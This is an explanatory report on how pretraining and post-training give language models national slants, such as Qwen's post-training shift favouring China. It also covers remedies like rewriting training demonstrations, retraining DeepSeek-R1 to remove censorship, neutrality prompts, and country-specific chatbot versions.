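Many models tend to choose the same letter whatever the question, so the researchers swapped which country was A and which was B, then averaged the two scores. A model that always gives A a probability of 90 percent scores +2.2 when China is A and −2.2 when China is B, which averages to zero.

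Each country also took both roles, and the researchers asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. The main analysis kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' choice usually reversed between the two questions, as it should if it reflects a real preference. Keeping 75 scenarios gave results in the same direction.

### What changed after post-training

These are the average scores for China when the researchers asked in English. One shift differs by 0.01 from the gap between the scores because of rounding.

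| Model family | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 | −0.73 to −0.15 | −2.77 to −0.96 | −2.04 to −0.72 |

Qwen changed most. Its chat model scored 2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour (e^2.91 ≈ 18). The base model's odds were about 0.86 to 1, so post-training multiplied the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the chat model's odds after post-training.

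Qwen's preference was as strong in routine incidents, such as disputes over maritime boundaries, as in political ones, such as disputes over sovereignty. The preference depended much more on the opponent, averaging +4.34 against the United States and +0.78 against Indonesia. Among invented countries, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so memories of real events can't fully explain the preference.

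Six of the seven families, all but Yi, moved towards their maker's side. A Western model counted as doing so if it moved away from China, even if it didn't favour its own country. Mistral's chat model, made in France, scored −1.46 for France in English, for example. The Western models also leaned against China least when the opponent was the United States, which is unexpected if they simply preferred the West.

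*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used opinion surveys and also found that post-training changes which country a model resembles. It compared nine open models before and after post-training. At first, all nine models' answers agreed more with Nigerian than with American respondents, but after post-training they agreed more with American ones. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

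### Reasons for doubt

Seven families is a small sample. If each were equally likely to move towards or away from its maker, at least six would move in the same direction 12.5 percent of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's base model had already been trained on instruction data and exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but they still count its shift. Without GLM, five of six families move in the same direction, and p in the first test rises to about 0.22.

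Some of the shifts may be existing leans that grew stronger. The six other base models all scored slightly below zero, and the Western models and Yi then moved further below it. Post-training often makes a model's answers more uniform. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to make thousands of open choices, such as naming a random butterfly, at each stage of training. The model kept repeating one answer on 17.8 percent of them after pretraining, 35.8 percent after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 51.5 percent by the end of post-training.

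If post-training only multiplied a model's log-odds by four, a base score of −0.7 would become −2.8 without the model having learned anything new about China. But no such multiplication could turn Qwen's −0.15 into +2.91. Qwen is the best evidence that post-training can create a national preference, and the paper's general conclusion depends heavily on this one model family.

The base models may also have leanings that the probe misses. A model that doesn't understand the format and always picks A scores zero, just like a model with no preference. Bladon and Bent reply that the probe did detect a preference in Qwen's chat model, but this doesn't show that it works on the base model. A simple control would be to ask the base model, in the same format, whose aircraft crossed the border. If it often got this wrong, its apparent neutrality about blame would be weak evidence that it has no preference.

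The odds of 18 to 1 don't describe what users would see either. When the researchers asked Qwen to explain its reasoning before choosing, it tended to pick B whichever country that was, so it chose for and against China almost equally often. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but only by about 2.3 to 1. Telling the model to be neutral also reduced the preference considerably but didn't remove it.

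The scenarios don't cover Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong or Tiananmen, because they had to make sense with either country in either role. These are the subjects on which Chinese developers have the strongest reasons to control their models' answers. The test also included only small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

### How both studies can be right

Waight and colleagues mostly measured a gap between languages in finished models, while Bladon and Bent measured a change between stages of training. A model can have both, as in this invented example, where higher scores are more favourable to China.

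| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Chat model | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The gap between languages is 0.4 at both stages, so it comes from pretraining. Post-training adds 2.0 in both languages. Researchers who tested only the chat model would find the 0.4 gap, while researchers who compared the two models only in English would find the 2.0 shift. Both teams could trace what they found to the correct stage, but either would be wrong to claim that it had found the only source.

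Bladon and Bent's results partly fit this pattern. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.32. If the direction were random, all seven would lean the same way less than 2 percent of the time. The average gap was larger in the chat models, at 0.52, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). The gap between languages therefore seems to exist before post-training, as the research on state media would predict.

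This evidence is modest. Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and that style alone might lead to answers more favourable to China. Two of the seven base models, GLM's and Mistral's, are also hard to interpret. Mistral's gave almost no probability to either letter.

Pretraining text may also explain less of the gap in commercial models than the experiment with Llama 2 suggests. Companies post-train their models in Chinese as well as English, and the demonstrations written in Chinese may describe China differently. Both studies could plausibly mean that a model learns several countries' accounts, partly tied to language, in pretraining and that post-training influences which one it gives.

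Neither study separates the effect of demonstrations from that of preference data. Bladon and Bent had only the first and last versions of each model, and Waight and colleagues gave every copy of Llama 2 the same fine-tuning examples.

### What models released stage by stage have shown

A few developers publish their models after each stage of training. The American OLMo family is especially useful because its training data are also public. Researchers who studied these models have blamed different stages, largely because they measured different things.

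Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of models by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". This method suits base models better than asking them to choose a lettered answer, because they were trained to predict text. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little overall after that, including in post-training. But preferring a stereotype about Italians is different from favouring the country where the model was made.

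Vo and colleagues found that the stage that appears responsible depends on how many ways each question is asked. They reworded each question as 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Preferences that survived the rewording rose only from 9.8 percent of questions after pretraining to 12.6 percent by the end of training, while preferences that disappeared after rewording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. An auditor who asks each question in only one way may therefore blame post-training for preferences that depend on the wording. Bladon and Bent tried three other wordings on Qwen and Mistral, and neither model switched which side it favored.

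Comparing models with their training data doesn't show which stage is responsible either. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's political positions correlated with those in its preference data at 0.93, almost as strongly as with those in its demonstrations. However, the pretraining data leaned in the same direction on every issue, so any stage could have produced the model's positions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant link between an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. But the demonstrations contained relevant text on only 15 of the cases, and the preference data on only 10, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

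Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the closest experiment to the one needed. They started with three base models and American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Every model first learned from demonstrations. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Others went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own attempts, and some went through both.

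On questions covered by the training data, every sequence of methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70 percent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model would give it more than 70 percent of the time. Demonstrations alone and sequences ending in DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than sequences ending in GRPO. On questions that the data didn't cover, models still moved towards the majority group, but less.

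In one experiment, a model that already leaned towards one party largely kept that lean after preference training (DPO) on balanced data. An auditor who found a lean after preference training could therefore blame the preference data when the earlier demonstrations were responsible. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and American groups, so it doesn't show how strongly either stage affects national framing in prose.

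### An experiment that would separate the stages

Bladon and Bent say the obvious next step is to test models released stage by stage, such as OLMo's. Researchers could put the same questions to OLMo 3 after each stage: pretraining, training on demonstrations, preference training and the final reinforcement learning. At every stage, they could compare the probabilities of "Falklands" and "Malvinas" in otherwise identical sentences, in both English and Spanish. For the later stages, raters from Britain and Argentina could also assess free answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) summarises such answers as the average probability that they support, oppose or stay neutral on a position.

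This would show when a lean appears, but not which data caused it. To find the cause, the researchers would have to train new copies of the model, changing the demonstrations and the preference data separately. The table gives invented results for answers about the Himalayan border, scored from −1 for fully Chinese framing to +1 for fully Indian framing.

| Demonstrations | Preference data | Final score |
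|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.00 |
| Indian framing | Balanced | 0.30 |
| Balanced | Indian framing | 0.10 |
| Indian framing | Indian framing | 0.55 |

The demonstrations alone add 0.30 and the preference data alone add 0.10. Together they add 0.55, which is 0.15 more than the sum, so each strengthens the other's effect. A researcher who had only the model in the last row would see a score of 0.30 after demonstrations and 0.55 after preference training, and might conclude that the preference data add 0.25, although they add only 0.10 to a model trained on balanced demonstrations.

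To include pretraining, the researchers could repeat all four runs with two more starting models, one with extra pretraining on state-coordinated news and one with extra pretraining on other news about the same events. That makes 12 combinations, or 60 training runs if each combination is run with five random seeds. A university could probably manage this with a small model.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either part of this experiment for national framing. Testing OLMo's stages could show how an American developer's choices affect a model, but not what happened to Qwen. Finding that out would require Alibaba to release the versions between its base and chat models, along with the data it used at each step. Without them, researchers could still train an open base model on public Chinese demonstrations such as COIG and test it before and after adding preference data.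 The results would show how those datasets affect a model, though Alibaba's data may be quite different.

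## Correcting the data or the model

Developers who find that a model favours one country's account can rewrite its training examples, retrain the finished model, give it instructions or offer different versions in different countries. Rewriting the examples takes the most human work, but anyone can read and judge the new ones. The other remedies are quicker, but it is harder to see what they have changed.

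### Rewriting a demonstration

In July 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. The United States calls this a mistake, and Iran calls it deliberate. The table gives three invented answers to the question "What happened to Iran Air Flight 655?"

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| American account | In July 1988, during a battle with Iranian gunboats, the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter. Its crew fired in self-defence, and 290 people died in a tragic accident. |
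| Bare minimum | In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. |
| Attributed accounts | In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in Iranian waters, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The United States says the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The US Navy's inquiry found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending, although the ship's own records showed it climbing. Iran says the attack was deliberate, because the airliner was on its scheduled route and sending a civilian signal. The inquiry confirmed both details. |

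The first version presents the American explanation as settled and omits that the ship was in Iranian waters. The second removes the slant but leaves out the dispute, so a reader wouldn't learn why Iranians and Americans still argue about the event. The second version also trains the model to stop after one sentence, and a dataset full of such answers could make it leave out evidence on other subjects.

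The third version is the best, but it is nearly five times as long as the second and takes much more work. If an editor needs half an hour to find both accounts and check the evidence, 2,000 such answers take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Deleting slanted examples takes less work, but the model then gives whatever account it learned in pretraining.

Attribution becomes false balance when it makes a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one. Just after the attack, American officials said that the airliner had been descending and had left its air corridor, but the navy's inquiry found that neither was true. A demonstration that attributed "descending" to Washington and "climbing" to Tehran would report both governments accurately and still mislead readers, because the ship's records show that the airliner was climbing. Iran's argument also has a gap, because the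 route and the signal show that the crew should have recognised an airliner, but not that they did. The third version would be fairer if it explained this.

A workable rule is to attribute judgements about motive and blame, state settled facts without attribution, and tell the reader when one account has better evidence. Some demonstrations should also show a government being plainly wrong, and not always the same government. Otherwise the model may learn to present two sides of everything, a danger that Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn of in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* and call "both-sidesism".

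Even careful rewriting can have side effects. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, balanced answers about economics changed GPT-4.1's answers to other political questions, so developers need to retest the model. They should also correct demonstrations before preference data, since Liu and colleagues found that an existing lean could largely remain after preference training on balanced examples.

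### More authors and more sources

One editor can't supply every missing account, so developers can recruit authors from more countries. This may help little if authors write only about their own country. Indian authors might write the answers about India and Chinese authors the answers about China, each with some national pride. The dataset would look balanced overall, but a user who asked about the Himalayan border could still get one country's account.

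The answer about the India-China border would be better if an Indian and a Chinese author wrote it together, with an editor from a third country. That takes three people instead of one, and when they can't agree, the answer should report the disagreement. Some authors would also take a legal risk, so a Russian contributor might not want to write that Germany and the Soviet Union were both aggressors in 1939. Exiles could write it instead, but their views may differ from those of people who stayed.

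Adding text in other languages may not cancel a language's lean, because the lean can change with the topic. In *Clash of Languages*, eleven models wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The researchers then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12 percent, but almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. Two languages that were far apart on democracy could be close on another topic, so developers would have to check each topic separately.

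### Two attempts to retrain DeepSeek-R1

A company can retrain another developer's model if that developer has released its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. In early 2025 two American companies retrained China's DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, named its version R1 1776, apparently after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Microsoft called its version MAI-DS-R1.

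*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity's team then collected 40,000 prompts on them, discarded any with personal information, and produced factual answers in R1's usual step-by-step style. The model card for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples from the public Tülu 3 data.

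| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| New training examples | Up to 40,000 | About 460,000 |
| Test prompts | 1,000 on subjects China often censors | 3,300 in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocked |
| Result for original R1 | Censored about 85% | Not given |
| Result after retraining | Censored none | Answered 99.3% |
| General ability | Nearly unchanged; 79.8% on a maths contest, down from 80.96% | About the same as R1 |

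Microsoft's model card has "blocked 99.3%", evidently a mistake for "unblocked". Microsoft found that R1 1776 did much worse than the original R1 on Chinese-language mathematics, a decline that Perplexity's published scores don't show.

Both companies removed nearly all the refusals, but neither tested for national framing. Perplexity's raters looked for evasive or censored answers, and Microsoft measured whether an answer was relevant to the question. An answer that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan could score well on relevance. A model could also get a perfect score on Perplexity's test and still have an American slant. GPT-4o censored nothing on that test, but the smaller GPT-4o mini strongly favoured American accounts over Chinese ones in Salnikov and colleagues' test.

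According to eWeek, Perplexity's researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect NVIDIA's share price. The original R1 made no prediction and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American companies. This is a clear improvement, because the question was about a share price, not sovereignty.

But it doesn't justify Perplexity's promise of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the *R1 1776* model card. Perplexity chose all 300 topics because China censors them, so the new examples weren't designed to correct any American framing, such as a one-sided account of Flight 655. They may even have added American framing. To find out, a tester could ask the original and retrained models about disputes that don't involve China and compare the answers.

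Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 on examples whose reasoning and answers R1 itself had generated. The retrained model may therefore have lost the refusals but kept some of R1's accounts of events.

Retraining a model to remove its censorship does not reveal a neutral model underneath, because the retrained model still depends on the pretraining text and on the new examples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses R1 as a case study and concludes that its censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model.

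Old behaviour can also return. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a compressed version of a smaller R1 1776 model refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. Perplexity's service had been running a compressed version, but the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Vals AI has found that a retuned model's old lean can come back. Auditors should therefore test the exact version that users get.

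### Telling the model to be neutral

An instruction to be neutral takes almost no effort to write, and a developer can change it in minutes. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app includes instructions to use neutral terms and to give several perspectives where people disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research in which many models took a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted that stance.

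Users' trust doesn't show that an answer is fair to other countries, though, since Republicans and Democrats might both trust the first version of the Flight 655 answer. An instruction to be neutral also relies on the model's idea of neutral wording, which comes from the same training as the slant. In tests closer to national framing, asking for unbiased answers had little effect on which country's account models chose, and telling Qwen to be neutral weakened its preference for China without removing it. A checker can at least see whether a model followed a specific instruction, such as "Give both countries' names for a disputed place".

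### A different version for each country

Separate national versions of a chatbot can solve a legal problem that better wording can't, because an Indian version could show India's official Himalayan border and a Chinese version could show China's. But two people can then ask the same question and get different facts without either of them knowing.

OpenAI is trying out national versions. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026) reported on a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government that would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI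 deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi signed further agreements with the company in November 2026.

OpenAI's published rules would forbid the most obvious abuses in consumer products such as ChatGPT. They allow localisation to change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, makes an exception for legal compliance. It isn't clear whether the consumer rules would cover a version made for government staff.

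The rules also depend on a distinction between tone and substance, which national framing easily blurs. A version for Argentina would naturally use "Malvinas", which is the ordinary Spanish name but also reflects one side's position. Changing "entered" to "liberated" could pass as a change of tone, and the user would see no notice because no content had been removed.

A developer can list the shared facts for each dispute and check that every national version includes them. For Flight 655, the list could include the 290 deaths, the ship's position and the fact that the aircraft was climbing. Each new country adds more answers to check, and ten disputes with thirty national versions each make 300.

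### Publishing the rules and sources

A developer that can't remove a slant can still help others find it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a public framework for how models should behave. Outsiders can compare a model's answers with such rules, but they also need the annotators' instructions and some sample answers to see how annotators applied them.

Standard disclosure forms can be unhelpful. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1 data summary card* marks the entries for text data "not applicable" and lists the 460,000 training examples under "other". To help readers check for national framing, a card would need to list the topics and countries covered, the example writers' nationalities, and any model that generated answers.

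Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" with much of this information, including the make-up of the teams that built and tested the model. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages. Labels don't remove a slant, however, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence the political decisions even of people who know about the bias.

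### Can a model be neutral?

Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce neutrality, because people with different ideologies disagree about what it is. A government could also use a neutrality rule to impose its own views. They prefer rules that make developers disclose the design choices that influence the views in a model's answers.

Fisher and colleagues agree that true neutrality is impossible. The middle of a political spectrum is still a position, and staying silent about a conflict tends to help the stronger side. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and having many models with different, openly declared leanings.

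Researchers can test how often a model takes a side on political questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side in about 21 percent. The questions were mostly American, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with the automatic labels only 75 percent of the time.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible. No answer about Flight 655 will affect readers in Tehran and Washington equally. But a developer can follow the same procedure for both countries, attributing their claims and checking their evidence in the same way, and outsiders can test whether it did.

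The two positions are easier to combine than they first appear. Buyl and colleagues object mainly to imposing neutrality by law, and Fisher and colleagues also want developers to disclose their models' biases. A company could publish its procedure, test its models against that procedure, and avoid calling the result neutral.

### Even-handed between two American parties

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political even-handedness within five weeks of each other. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

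| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 | 1,350 pairs |
| Topics | 100, from US party platforms and cultural debates | 150, mainly from current US politics |
| Comparison | Five questions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Matching requests from opposing sides |
| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness; the others scored 66% to 97% |

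Even the neutral questions on a scale like this can have a national frame. One of OpenAI's, "What role does the border play in security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests?", doesn't name the country. A model could answer as if the question were about the United States, give Republicans and Democrats equal space, leave out the Mexican government's view and probably still score well. OpenAI's judge penalises answers that omit legitimate viewpoints, but the topics come from American party platforms, so little would prompt it to check for foreign ones.

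Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer in ways that wouldn't identify it as conservative or liberal. A model could do this and still be recognisably American. Anthropic acknowledges that its test focused on US politics and didn't assess debates in other countries. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that early results suggest its framework "generalizes globally".

That may be true of some kinds of bias. When *Clash of Languages* applied a version of Anthropic's method, all 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. But three judges gave the same answers overall scores from 85.9 to 97.2 percent, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference. Their agreement on the weak topics doesn't show that the test would detect a national slant.

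*Poli-Bias* is a better starting point because it swaps countries instead of parties. Its main score runs from 0, for equal treatment, to 15. The researchers compared countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with invented countries and with pairs such as France and Germany. All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5 122B, and appeared mostly in loaded wording and in how the models assigned responsibility. A company could publish this kind of score beside its results on party politics.

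### Whose perspective is it?

Estonia illustrates the strongest case for letting a country adapt a model. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940 and annexed it after an election that excluded almost all opposition candidates. The Russian government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. A foreign model that presented both accounts to Estonian pupils as equally credible would mislead them about their own history.

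Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, and OpenAI acknowledges that few countries can build a leading model themselves. A model from abroad won't be free of national framing, so a country that rejects its own version may get another country's instead. Estonians can also argue about their school curriculum in public and vote out the government responsible for it.

People who live under censorship can reply that they have no such control. For them, the country's perspective means the government's, and a foreign chatbot may be one of the few places where they can read another account. They lose that if the chatbot adopts the official line. Waight and colleagues found that models already tend to favour those in power more where the press is less free, and training a model to follow the government's line would probably make this worse.

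Albergotti points out that some users could switch to open models that run on their own computers, but they would need the right equipment and skills. For most people, continued access to the ordinary version matters more. OpenAI plans to keep offering it in the UAE, with notices where local law prohibits an answer. An Emirati civil servant could then ask both versions about the same event and see what the government's version leaves out, unless both omit the same passage because of local law.
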